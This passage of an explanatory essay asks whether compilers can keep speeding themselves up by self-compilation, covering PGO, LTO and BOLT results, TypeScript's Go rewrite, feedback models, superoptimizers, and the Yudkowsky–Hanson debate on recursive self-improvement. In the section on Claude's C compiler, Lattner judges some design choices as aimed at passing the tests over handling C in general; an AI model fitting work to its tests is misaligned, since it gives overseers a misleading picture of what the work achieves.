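| Clang 6, 2018 | BOLT | Clang with PGO and LTO | building Clang on a 20-core Xeon server | 15.0% speedup |
| GCC 8.2, 2018 | BOLT | GCC with PGO | building Clang on an Intel server | 7.45% speedup |
| Clang, 2020 | PGO | Clang without PGO | building Firefox on Mozilla's machines | up to 9% less time |
| rustc, 2020 | PGO, both halves | rustc without PGO | real programs on a Ryzen 1700X | 10–16% less time for most |
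| rustc, 2022 | LTO, Rust half | rustc with PGO | the Rust project's benchmarks | 4.1% fewer instructions on average |
| rustc, 2022 | BOLT, LLVM half | rustc with PGO | the Rust project's benchmarks | up to 5% fewer processor cycles |
| Go 1.21, 2023 | PGO | the previous release | not stated | builds up to 6% faster |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare. In both cases the developers gathered the profile while building GCC and then timed a build of Clang, so they didn't test the compiler on the program they had tuned it for. But the starting points differ, because Panchenko and colleagues had to leave LTO out of GCC when the build failed with it. GCC gained only half as much as Clang, even though a compiler built without LTO might be expected to leave more for BOLT to improve. The figures don't show whether GCC's code was better arranged to begin with or BOLT suited it less well.

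The rows for rustc in 2020 and 2022 use different measures. Woerister first counted instructions, as Rust's developers usually do because the count varies little from run to run. PGO reduced the count by about 5 percent, which he thought hardly justified a build that took almost three times as long. He then checked clock times and saw reductions of around 15 percent. Clock times are noisy, so he increased the number of runs from one to twenty, and the time to compile most real programs still fell by 10 to 16 percent.

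Woerister's explanation was that PGO makes better use of the instruction cache, which saves time without removing any instructions. The Clang measurements support this. On a Clang that already had PGO and LTO, BOLT reduced the number of instructions by only 0.7 percent, but it reduced the number of jumps to another place in the code by 44.3 percent. The 4.1 percent for LTO may therefore understate the time users saved. Woerister also warned that his results came from a single processor, and that another might give quite different numbers.

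The figure for Go is the least certain. According to the release notes, the 6 percent is a maximum and came "largely" from PGO, so other changes contributed. Phoronix's *Go 1.21 Enabling PGO For Faster Performance, Tuned Garbage Collector* gave about 2 to 4 percent shortly before the release. The release notes also report that most Go programs in a representative set gained 2 to 7 percent from PGO, so Go's compiler benefits about as much as an ordinary Go program.

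The Rust Project's *Optimized build of the compiler* reports a gain of up to 15 percent for rustc from profile-guided optimization (PGO), in line with Woerister's result. Woerister also mentions a claim in Clang's documentation of up to 20 percent from PGO. Mozilla's 9 percent is for a whole Firefox build.

All these techniques easily pass the break-even test, because the rebuilt compiler does no extra work on users' programs and any speedup saves them time. The extra work falls on the project that builds the compiler. In February 2023, one optimized Linux build of rustc took two and a half hours. It compiled LLVM four times and went through four builds of rustc, each of which compiled rustc twice. Developers had to wait that long before they could start measuring the effect of a change. Kobzol later saved about 15 minutes per build by reordering the steps, which removed two unnecessary rebuilds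 of rustc.

### Which gains add up

The gains from two techniques can add up if they improve different code, or the same code in different ways. Woerister found that the reductions from applying PGO to LLVM and to the Rust half of rustc added up well, because each profile affected only its own half. The benefit to a user depends on where the compiler spends its time. An optimized build of WebRender, a graphics library, spends over 80 percent of its time in LLVM, so making the Rust half take 5 percent less time saves at most 1 percent of the total. A run that only checks a program for errors hardly uses LLVM, so it gets almost the full 5 percent.

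The gains from PGO, LTO and BOLT overlap, but each technique makes some improvements that the others do not. Panchenko and colleagues report a maximum speedup from BOLT of 52.1 percent for compilers built without PGO or LTO, and of 20.4 percent for compilers built with them. PGO and LTO had evidently already made some of the improvements BOLT would have made.

Kobzol gives the average effect, measured in instructions, of six changes to rustc's build in 2022. Five improved the profiles, for instance by gathering them from more programs or by preventing one run from overwriting another's counts, and the sixth was link-time optimization (LTO).

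| Change to the build | Average change in instructions |
|---|---|
| Profile LLVM on more programs | −2.48% |
| Update the programs used for profiling | −0.75% |
| Keep rustc's profiles in separate files | −0.34% |
| Profile rustc on more kinds of program | −0.51% |
| Keep LLVM's profiles in separate files | −0.63% |
| LTO for the Rust half | −4.10% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 8.5 percent fewer instructions, with no improvement to the compiler's source. The total is approximate because the benchmarks changed during the year. It also somewhat overstates the gain. Kobzol calls the second change "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy", since it tuned rustc on programs that the project also used to measure it.

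Several other attempts brought no clear gain. A refined form of PGO, which keeps separate counts for each place that calls a procedure, gave no clear improvement in LLVM. Kobzol dropped it after talking to BOLT's maintainers and concluding that BOLT already made basically the same improvements. Fat LTO brought no real improvement over thin LTO and took far longer. LTO didn't speed up rustdoc, Rust's documentation tool, possibly because rustdoc spends most of its time in compiler code that already had LTO.

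The closest example in Rust's records to the pure case, a compiler rebuilt with a better version of its own optimizer, is an upgrade from around April 2022. Kobzol switched the build servers from LLVM 13 to LLVM 14 for compiling LLVM, whose source stayed the same. Compile times barely changed, but rustc's peak memory use fell by 4.75 percent on average. In terms of the hundred-second compiler, programmers had spent at most a year improving the optimizer, and the share g that it took off the compiler's running time was close to zero. This suggests that a new version of a mature optimizer brings little further gain, but one upgrade is not much evidence, and Chez Scheme's compiler gained 25 to 30 percent from single releases when its optimizer was young.

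Kobzol expected his gains to last because each build with PGO or LTO applies the technique afresh to the current source. When a developer speeds up one procedure by hand, the gain disappears if a colleague later rewrites it. PGO and LTO keep the compiler a certain percentage faster than it would otherwise be, but that percentage doesn't grow, and Kobzol acknowledges that there are only so many such techniques. The project had held off on one of them, letting rustc use newer processor instructions, which would have saved about 2 percent of cycles but stopped the compiler from running on some old machines.

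### Compile times between releases

The one-time gain can easily disappear as developers add passes and features to a compiler. In *Make LLVM fast again*, Hasnain quotes a post complaining that each LLVM release was a few percent slower than the last, and that LLVM 10, released in 2020, had made Rust compilation 10 percent slower. If a rebuild cuts compile time by 10 percent and each later release adds 3 percent, then after four releases the compiler is slower than it was before the rebuild. LLVM releases come about every six months, so the gain would last less than two years.

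The trend at LLVM has since improved. A reply in the forum thread *If LLVM is so slow is anything being done about it?* reports that optimized builds became about 20 percent faster over three years. Unoptimized builds became about 3 percent slower, mostly because C++'s standard library had grown, giving the compiler more text to read in each program. Slides published by LLVM (2025) show that time spent in the back end, which writes machine code, fell by 18 percent for x86 processors and 13 percent for ARM between versions 18 and 20.

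Programmers achieved this by changing LLVM's source. LLVM often looks things up in hash tables, which stay fast as they grow but still take some time at every lookup. In one case the programmers numbered a program's blocks and stored facts about them in an array indexed by those numbers, which made one common analysis faster. An optimizer wouldn't have made this change, because it can't generally determine that an array would serve the same purpose as a hash table.

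Rust's recent record is similar. Nethercote's *How to speed up the Rust compiler in December 2025* (2025) reports that compile times fell by an average of 3.19 percent from late May to the end of June 2025 and by 2.65 percent from July to early December. The developers changed their test machine in between, and the new machine alone cut times by about 20 percent, far more than six months of work on the compiler did. Nethercote counts even the small improvements as a success, because new features and bug fixes often slow a compiler down and its "natural tendency" without performance work is to get slower.

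One of his own changes shows how ordinary the work can be. In frequently run code, rustc was computing a value that only a debugging message needed. He made it compute the value only when the message was requested, which removed more than 3 percent of instructions in the best case.

Rustc's move to LLVM 21 during the same period had a less clear effect. It reduced instructions by 1.70 percent and processor cycles by 0.90 percent, but wall-clock time rose by 0.26 percent. Nethercote wasn't sure how to interpret this, and a difference that small could be noise. Users may not notice gains of this size. The Rust Project acknowledged in a 2026 goal document that, despite gradual improvements to rustc, the experience of developing in Rust "has not materially improved in recent years".

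A compiler's time on its own source can also hide a large slowdown on other programs. In December 2025, zmodem reported in *16% compile-time slowdown after clang #161671* that a single change to Clang had made builds of the Chromium web browser 16 percent slower. Compiling Clang with itself took only 1.5 percent longer, probably because the change affected C++ features that Chromium uses heavily and Clang uses little. Hague's objection to Wirth's test therefore applies to losses as well as gains.

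### TypeScript's move to Go

The largest recent speedup of a self-hosting compiler came from giving up self-hosting. TypeScript is Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, the language of web pages. It adds types, which state what kind of data each name may hold. Its compiler checks the types and then removes them, leaving ordinary JavaScript. Until recently the compiler was itself written in TypeScript. Microsoft announced in March 2025 that it was moving the compiler to Go, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Releases TypeScript 7.0 with a Native Go Compiler* (2026) describes the first stable version, released on 8 July 2026.

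Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) compares the old and new compilers on five large projects. By default the new one checks types with four workers, which are parts of the program that run at the same time, and users can ask for more:

| Project | TypeScript 6 | TypeScript 7, 4 workers | TypeScript 7, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 125.7 s | 10.6 s | 7.51 s |
| Sentry | 139.8 s | 15.7 s | 12.08 s |
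| Bluesky | 24.3 s | 2.8 s | 2.01 s |
| Playwright | 12.8 s | 1.47 s | 1.16 s |
| tldraw | 11.2 s | 1.46 s | 1.06 s |

The new compiler is 7.7 to 11.9 times as fast as the old one with four workers, and 10.6 to 16.7 times as fast with eight. The vendor produced these figures, but the projects are public and anyone can repeat the test. Teams that adopted the compiler report similar gains. Slack's automatic type check went from about 7.5 minutes to 1.25.

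Microsoft attributes the speedup to native code, several threads sharing the same memory, and new optimizations. Parallel work accounts for a good part of it, since doubling the number of type-checking workers makes the builds 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The table doesn't separate the effect of native code from that of parallel work, because even the four-worker figures include both. Developers can measure the effect of native code more directly with a setting that turns off parallel work.

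Recompiling the old compiler with itself could not have produced any of this. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0 RC* (2026) describes it as a bootstrapped program that compiled to JavaScript. When it compiled itself, it therefore produced its own source with the types removed, which a JavaScript engine had to translate into machine code every time it ran. The compiler didn't generate machine code or try to make programs faster, and a second compilation would have produced the same JavaScript as the first.

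The parallel type checker needed new design decisions that an optimizer could not have made. Files in a project depend on each other's types, and the order in which the compiler checks them can occasionally affect the result. Microsoft's developers gave each worker its own view of the program, accepted that workers would sometimes repeat each other's work, and always assigned the same files to the same workers.

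Microsoft could instead have written a TypeScript compiler that emits machine code and used it to compile the existing compiler's source. Self-compilation would then have delivered a large gain in one step, but somebody would still have had to write the machine-code generator, as Hart and Levin did for Lisp.

Like Go's developers in 2015, the TypeScript team kept the old compiler's structure and logic so that the new one would give matching results. Some differences remain, mainly in how the new compiler treats plain JavaScript files. Other tools also can't yet call it from their own code. Microsoft expects to add that ability in version 7.1, and developers who need it can run version 6 alongside version 7 until then.

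## Can the loop be kept going by letting the optimizer search longer?

A compiler can gain from more than one round of self-compilation if its optimizer has more possible changes than it can try within a time limit and keeps the improvements it finds. Compiling such a compiler with itself makes it faster, so in the next round it tries more changes within the same limit, and the next binary may be faster still. The proof that stage 3 equals stage 2 doesn't apply here, because the output depends on the compiler's speed as well as its source.

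How far this can go depends on how much speed the extra searching buys.

### Feedback strength

Suppose the optimizer stops after an hour, an hour's search makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. The faster compiler does 1.2 times as much searching in an hour, so it finds improvements worth 1.2 × 20 = 24 percent. It starts from the same source as before, so the 24 percent replaces the 20 percent rather than adding to it.

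Let s(n) be the compiler's speed after n rounds, with the original speed as 1. Then:

```
s(n+1) = 1 + k × s(n)        with k = 0.2
```

| Round | Search done, in hours of the original compiler's work | Speed of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.248 |
| 4 | 1.248 | 1.2496 |

The number k is the feedback strength, the further gain that each unit of gain produces when it is fed back. The first round's gain of 0.2 leads to another 0.04 in the second round, which leads to another 0.008 in the third, and so on. The speed settles where another round changes nothing, so that s = 1 + k × s. Solving for s gives

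```
s = 1 / (1 − k)
```

which is 1.25 when k is 0.2. The first round supplies 20 of the 25 points. In general it supplies the share 1 − k of the total gain, so a loop with weak feedback looks much like a one-time gain with a small tail.

| Feedback strength k | Speed at which the loop settles | Share of the gain from the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% |
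| 1 | never settles, rises by 1 each round | – |
| 1.1 | never settles, each rise 10% larger than the last | – |

In this model k is also the gain from the first round, so a loop that never settled would need an optimizer that doubled the compiler's speed in that round. Rebuilding a modern compiler usually makes it 5 to 15 percent faster. At 15 percent, the loop would settle at 1 / 0.85 times the original speed, or about 17.6 percent faster, and all the later rounds together would add 2.6 points. Even that estimate is too high, because most of the techniques behind those figures don't search until they reach a time limit.

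Compiler developers also have a good reason to avoid time limits. With a limit in seconds, a compiler's output would depend on how busy the machine was, so comparing stages 2 and 3 would be useless as a test. They usually limit a search by the number of steps or the size of the resulting code. A faster compiler reaches that limit sooner but finds the same improvements, so the loop still stops at stage 2.

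### When more search finds less

The linear model assumes that the second hour of search is as productive as the first. A sensible optimizer tries the most promising changes first, so later hours should bring less. One way to express this is to suppose that each doubling of the search makes the result 10 percent faster:

```
s(n+1) = A × s(n)^a        with A = 1.2 and 2^a = 1.1, so a ≈ 0.1375
```

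A is the speed that the original compiler achieves in its hour, and a measures how much extra search increases speed. The speeds are now 1.200, 1.230 and 1.235, and further rounds stay at 1.235 to three decimal places. The second round adds 3 points instead of the linear model's 4, and the third adds less than half a point. Solving s = A × s^a gives the limit, A^(1/(1−a)).

The value of a matters far more than the value of A. If a is below 1, the speed settles whatever the first round achieved. With A at 1.2:

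| a | Effect of doubling the search | Speed after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1375 | result 1.1 times as fast | 1.235 |
| 0.5 | result 1.4 times as fast | 1.44 |
| 1 | result twice as fast | 6.2 |
| 1.2 | result 2.3 times as fast | 114 |

If a were 1, the gain would compound at 20 percent a round. Doubling the optimizer's running time would also double any program's speed, and ten doublings would make the program about a thousand times as fast. Programmers don't leave their optimizers running over the weekend, as they would if this were true. That is decent everyday evidence that a is well below 1, although it doesn't give a figure.

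### The fastest equivalent program

An a of 1 could not last in any case. On a given machine, every correct version of the compiler takes some whole number of steps to compile the compiler's source, so some version takes the fewest. If the original needs 100 seconds and the fastest possible version needs 20, recompiling can never make the compiler more than 5 times as fast as the original. To go further, developers would have to change what the compiler produces, for example by dropping a pass.

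The bound is loose. A compiler that recognised its own source and copied out a stored binary would compile itself extremely fast, and it would count as equivalent if it compiled all other programs as before. But it would still have to read the source and write the binary.

No algorithm can always find the fastest equivalent program. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a program Q that accepts a number n, runs P for n steps, and prints 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. If P never finishes, Q prints 0 for every n, and the fastest equivalent program just prints 0. A perfect optimizer applied to Q would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

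Ordinary optimizers make only changes that they can show to be safe, so they miss improvements whose safety they can't establish. A compiler therefore usually stops improving well before it reaches its fastest version. A better optimizer is nearly always possible, but running the existing one longer may not produce it, because the necessary change may not be one it can try.

### Profiling the compiler a second time

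Profile-guided optimization is another way to make successive binaries differ, and GCC's developers have come close to running it in a loop. A profile changes the optimizer's decisions, which results in a different compiler, and running that compiler could produce a new profile.

In GCC's profiled build of 2017, the compiler with counters first built the support libraries, which served as its training run, and then built the final GCC. Liška (2017), in *Introduce 4-stages profiledbootstrap to get a better profile*, pointed out two faults. The libraries were too narrow a sample of GCC's work. The counters also kept running during the final build, so the profile changed while that build was using it, and the compiler's decisions changed as a result. He proposed an extra stage in which the compiler with counters would compile all of GCC just for training.

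His colleague Markus Trippelsdorf measured the effect by compiling a large C++ test program ten times with each version:

| Final GCC | Time to compile the test program | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training stage | 15.80 s | 73.07 billion |
| With it | 15.79 s | 73.11 billion |

The difference is less than a tenth of a percent, and Trippelsdorf called the apparent speedup "in the noise". But in August Liška noticed that the last stage of the new build wasn't loading any profile files, because they were in the wrong folders. He fixed this in October by correcting a folder name. If the fault was already there in May, the second row doesn't show what better training can do.

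In the same discussion Jan Hubicka, another GCC developer, expected larger gains from improving the formula GCC uses to score procedures for inlining when it has a profile. He admitted that it was still basically the first formula he had written, and that nobody had experimented with its settings. With link-time optimization, which gives GCC many more procedures to choose from, he thought there was probably "a lot of low hanging fruit". A person would have to change the formula, because collecting more profiles would not alter it.

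Two years later, *Enhancements to profiledbootstrap*, the proposal on GCC's mailing list that described the profiled build, also included a real second round. Many of GCC's optimizations run only when a profile is available, so the compiler had not used them during training, and the first profile contained no data on how their code ran. The proposal therefore put counters into the training stage's compiler as well. That compiler used the first profile to build GCC, running the additional optimizations, and its counts formed a second profile for another build.

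The second profile produced a different compiler, but the developer hadn't measured whether it was faster. The difference alone is weak evidence that the new profile had an effect, because he found that two builds from the same profile sometimes arranged procedures in a different order.

A third round will probably gain little. A faster binary built from the same source takes the same path through that source when it does the same work, so it produces the same counts. The second profile differs from the first because the compiler was doing new work. In a third round it would do almost the same work again, so the counts would hardly change.

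### Searching for the best instructions

A superoptimizer searches for the best sequence of instructions for a small piece of a program, whereas an ordinary optimizer applies rules that people have written. A superoptimizer is the closest real counterpart to the optimizer in the two models, because it can always use more search time.

The extra time helps so little because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length. Suppose there are 1,000 choices for each instruction, counting the different registers and numbers it can use. Then there are a million sequences of two instructions and a billion of three, so each added instruction multiplies the work by 1,000. A compiler that runs 25 percent faster can check 1.25 times as many sequences in the same time, which extends the length it can cover by about 0.03 of an instruction.

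*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) describes STOKE, a superoptimizer for x86 processors that makes random changes to a short piece of code without loops, rather than trying every sequence. It scores each result for correctness and speed. It usually keeps changes that improve the score, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, to get past dead ends. Starting from code that LLVM had compiled without optimization, STOKE matched or beat GCC's `-O3`, a high optimization setting, and in one arithmetic routine for cryptography its code was 1.6 times as fast. That gain is far larger than most compilers get from a rebuild, but it applies to a routine of a few dozen instructions, while a compiler has millions and its running time is spread across them.

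Souper works on LLVM's intermediate code, the form LLVM uses for a program while optimizing it. It takes small calculations from the program and uses a solver, a program for logical and arithmetical problems, to find a replacement that needs less computation and always gives the same answer. In *Souper*, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2017) tried it on Clang, LLVM's own compiler. With Souper as an extra pass, LLVM produced a Clang binary about 3 megabytes (4.4 percent) smaller than usual. This result covers only one round and shows a reduction in size, which doesn't necessarily make the binary faster.

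Developers have also improved LLVM by reading Souper's suggestions, picking out useful ones and writing them into LLVM's source by hand as general rules. Each rule changes the translation function C, so it applies to every later program with little computation and no new search. But a person has to see that a saving in one program is an instance of a more general pattern.

Handwritten rules can also be replaced with learned ones. *MLGO* (Trofin and colleagues, 2021) used a small neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, to decide what LLVM should inline when the user wants a small binary. During training, LLVM repeatedly compiled a collection of programs, and the training method adjusted the network towards choices that made them smaller. The trained network produced binaries up to 7 percent smaller than those from LLVM's existing setting for small code.

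Once trained, the network makes the same choices however fast the compiler runs, so recompiling LLVM with it reaches a fixed point in the usual way. Speed could matter during training, since a faster compiler completes more trial compilations in a day. But the network still worked well on programs that had changed in the months after its training, which suggests that frequent retraining would have added little.

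### Language models that write compiler rules

None of the systems so far change the compiler's source, apart from the rules that people copied in from Souper. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of it, can write new source, including a translation rule the compiler never had. This removes the main reason self-compilation stalls, which is that every round starts from the same source.

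Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes an early case from June 2025. Alex Gaynor, of the AI company Anthropic, was improving a data library when he noticed that LLVM was missing an optimization for division that rounds up. He used Alive2, a verification tool, to confirm that the optimization would preserve the program's behaviour. He hadn't worked on compilers for years, so he gave the test cases to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and asked it to write the optimization. Gaynor reviewed the code carefully before submitting it, and Claude Code helped make the changes LLVM's reviewers asked for. The optimization then became part of LLVM.

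Gaynor found the missing rule, chose the goal and judged the result. Claude did the work in between, which would have taken him a long time. Rebuilding LLVM with itself now gives it the speedup from this rule once, and that speedup is probably very small unless LLVM often divides and rounds up. The rule doesn't make Claude any better at finding the next one.

*Magellan* (2026) automates more of the work. It uses AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, to search for new compiler heuristics, the rules of thumb an optimizer uses to decide things like what to inline. People still supplied the problems, which came from LLVM and from XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. A longer loop is conceivable with XLA. If a new heuristic made XLA's output faster, developers could train the next language model more cheaply, and that model might write better heuristics. The strength of this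 feedback would depend on what share of a new model's cost the heuristic saved and how much better a model the savings could buy.

### A compiler written by Claude

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. Each copy ran in an endless loop, picking up a new task whenever it finished the last. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

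Carlini chose the goal and some of the design, and spent most of his effort on the tests. When the agents first tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. He then had GCC compile a random selection of the kernel's files and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had compiled, and each agent could look for a different bug. GCC, the product of decades of human work, thus served as the standard of correctness.

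He assigned one agent to speed up the compiler itself and another to make its output more efficient. But even with all its optimizations on, the new compiler produces slower code than GCC does with all optimizations off.

The compiler can't compile itself, because it reads C and its source is in Rust. If someone translated it into C and compiled it with its own binary, the result would probably be slower than the same source compiled by GCC. Carlini doesn't report using the compiler in Claude's development, and there would have been little reason to.

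The project also suggests that searching longer doesn't always help. The agents could have gone on indefinitely, but near the end, new features and fixes "frequently broke existing functionality". Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but didn't fully succeed. One was the size of the code that starts Linux on an x86 machine. It has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's version took more than 60, so the agents called GCC for that part.

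Using a better model helped more than running more rounds. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. That conclusion applies to one model in one setup and doesn't show how far a later model could get.

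Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, studied the compiler's source code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls it a competent textbook implementation with a design much like LLVM's, and sees "nothing novel" in it. He thinks some design choices aim at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general, and that the compiler won't do well far beyond its test suite. In his view, such systems do well when success is easy to measure, but compilers have historically advanced through new concepts that no existing test could score.

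Lattner's argument is strong for new designs and weaker for new heuristics. Nobody can run a test suite on an idea for a new kind of intermediate code. But a machine can score an inlining rule by the speed or size of the compiled programs, so it can try thousands of rules and keep the best. A loop that improved only heuristics could therefore run without a person judging each step, though it would still be searching for the best settings of a design that people had chosen.

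### Self-compilation with a proof

A compiler that rewrote its own source again and again would also need a way to stay correct. In his 2026 essay *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala proposes a compiler that compiles itself repeatedly, searches large numbers of alternative programs in parallel, and comes with a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve meaning.

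The proof needs to be done only once. It establishes that the compiler's output always behaves like its input, and the compiler's own source is one possible input. If one version is correct, the version it compiles from that source is correct too, and by induction so is every later version. CakeML, a verified compiler, already compiles itself this way. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't, because it compiles C but is written in another language.

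The induction guarantees that the hundredth version is as correct as the first, but not that any version is faster than the one before, although Chlipala hopes the compiler will do "a better job each time". An ordinary verified compiler would reach its fixed point at stage 2. His might go further because it searches, in which case the same two models apply and the gain depends on how much more speed the extra search finds. He presents the compiler as a challenge for researchers and reports no results.

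Chlipala also warns that the proof covers only the properties its writers thought to state. A source program has many correct translations, and a compiler that searches must be free to choose among them. If many users share such a compiler, one user's confidential source could influence the translations chosen for another user, even though every translation is correct. He suggests proving that the compiler picks one fixed behaviour from a set that people have already judged safe. Running time needs separate attention because it can reveal secrets even when a program's answers don't, and the purpose of an optimizer is to change it.

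Language models may make verified compilers easier to build. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) presents a compiler for which Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs. Lean is a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. With proofs like these, a self-improvement loop could accept new compiler source without a person checking each translation rule for errors. But the loop would keep gaining speed only if it kept getting new rules that made the compiler's output faster.

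## What separates a loop that stalls from one that compounds?

A compiler that recompiles itself speeds up only once because its loop fails three conditions for compounding. Each improvement has to change what the system can produce, not only how quickly it produces it. The improvement also has to act on whatever limits further improvement. Finally, each round has to produce at least as large a gain as the one before.

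### Three conditions

Recompiling a compiler with its own new optimizer makes it faster but doesn't change its output, since optimization preserves a program's meaning. The extra speed helps the next round only if the system can use the time saved to get better results, as a compiler that searches until a time limit can. Chess programs can also do this. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), an unchanged chess program looks further ahead on a faster computer, and each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to its rating. But better programs have gained much more. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on hardware that did 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion because people had written better rules for choosing moves.

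The supply of new translation rules limits a mature compiler, and making the compiler faster doesn't add to that supply. It does save the developers some waiting. Suppose they spend a tenth of their working time waiting for the compiler. If the compiler becomes twice as fast, each improvement takes them 95 percent as long as before. If compiling took no time at all, each improvement would take 90 percent as long, which would raise the pace of improvement by only 11 percent.

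To meet the condition on returns, a loop needs a feedback strength k of at least 1. But whether returns are growing can depend on the unit of measurement. If compile time falls from 100 seconds to 90 and then to 81, the second round saves fewer seconds than the first but adds more to the number of programs compiled per hour.

### One bond or reinvested interest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses the self-optimizing compiler as an example of a stalled loop in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He compares it to a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all, until a friend persuades him to buy a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The man plans to spend the $500 too. Over t years he now earns 100,500 × t dollars instead of 100,000 × t. He has used past earnings to raise his income, but the extra income won't raise it again. Yudkowsky says the compiler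 is in the same position after it has sped itself up once.

The man does better if he buys more bonds with the interest. In one of the essay's examples he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, so his holding grows by 4 percent a year:

| Years | Yearly interest if he spends it all | Yearly interest if he reinvests 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
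| 10 | $5,000 | $7,400 |
| 20 | $5,000 | $10,960 |
| 50 | $5,000 | $35,530 |

Yudkowsky describes the difference as a change from one kind of equation to another. Let y be the total so far and t the time:

```
without feedback     y = F(t)
with feedback        dy/dt = F(y)
```

Here dy/dt is the rate at which y grows. In the first equation, the total y depends only on elapsed time, while in the second, its growth rate depends on the total already reached. If F multiplies its input by a constant A, the first equation gives a straight line, y = A × t, and the second gives exponential growth, e^(A×t).

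Yudkowsky's other example starts from the trend that computer chips double in speed every eighteen months. He imagines that the engineers who design the chips are software running on them. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. The speed would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky says this won't happen, since physics doesn't allow infinite computation in finite time. He uses the example to show how far feedback can change the shape of a growth curve.

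The equations are better as an illustration than as a general law. If F is the square root, the version without feedback gives y = √t, while the version with feedback gives about t²/4, which soon overtakes it. This contradicts Yudkowsky's claim, in the discussion below the essay, that the version with feedback will be slower than the original when returns grow more slowly than linearly. For a compiler at its fixed point, recompiling adds no speed, so F(y) is zero and y stays constant.

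### The windfall test

Yudkowsky's test for strong feedback is to add a sudden windfall and see whether the rate of growth changes. Suppose a man finds $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, the windfall makes no long-term difference to how his income grows. If he always invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his income directly. A man who invests 0.1 percent of everything he earns also has a lasting loop, but it's so weak that the effect would take a long time to notice.

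A compiler's windfall could be a machine ten times as fast. The hundred-second compiler took 82.5 seconds to compile its own source once it had reached stage 2, and on the new machine it takes 8.25. It produces the same stage 3 file as before, so another round still adds no speed. The windfall makes the compiler ten times as fast, but its rate of growth from one round to the next remains zero.

A compiler that searches until a time limit gets a little more from the new machine. In the model where each doubling of the search makes the result 10 percent faster, the compiler settled at 1.235 times its original speed. With ten times as much searching, it settles at about 1.78 times, comparing the binaries on the same machine, and then stops improving again. In the linear model, the same increase raises the feedback strength from 0.2 to 2, and the loop never settles. This mainly shows that the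 linear model is unrealistic for long searches.

Yudkowsky also tried the test on Intel. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would rise from eighteen months to nineteen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, and fall to seventeen if they received sealed computers from ten years in the future. He invited people from Intel to correct him, and a former engineer replied that designers rely on physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, and that the quality of these simulations usually depends on computing power. He estimated that a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead.

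But the engineer expected much less effect on manufacturing methods, which determine how many transistors fit on a chip. Developing those methods takes many physical experiments that faster computers wouldn't speed up. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't known how much chipmakers depended on simulation. Both men were estimating, and the engineer called his comparison rough, but he knew the work first-hand. By his account, faster computers would transform one part of chipmaking and barely affect another, so only someone who knows where the bottleneck is can get a clear answer from the test.

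### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist, objected to the word "recursive" in the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*. The word can mean accelerating growth, or it can mean a loop of factors that each help the next. Hanson pointed out that some loops of the second kind don't accelerate, so nobody can assume that a given loop does, even one in which sped-up researchers look for ways to speed themselves up.

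A loop can stall even when its two factors help each other. Suppose each unit of gain in a compiler's speed adds half a unit to its developers' productivity, and each unit of gain in their productivity adds half a unit to the compiler's speed. One trip round the loop turns a gain of 1 into 0.25, and the next turns that into about 0.06, so the compiler's total gain settles at about 1.33. The strengths of the two links multiply, and the loop keeps going only if their product is at least 1.

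Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. He used "recursion" for the difference between a version of a system whose progress depends on time and a version whose progress depends on what it has already achieved. Hanson answered that this left open which AI systems would be of the second kind. He also noted that a yes-or-no definition didn't fit Yudkowsky's earlier remark that Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, was "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky explained that Engelbart's inventions were like bonds with a low rate of interest, because they sped up his engineering but not enough to lead to many more inventions.

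This explanation makes sense, but it concedes much of Hanson's point, because the outcome now depends on how strong the feedback is, and the equation doesn't determine that. Hanson also complained that the model was "extremely stark" and lacked terms that even basic economic models of growth contain. He didn't list them there, but such models typically include labour, capital and some form of diminishing returns. A bond pays the same 5 percent on every dollar, whereas an optimizer's later passes work on programs from which earlier passes have already removed the easiest waste.

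### Tyler's larger loop

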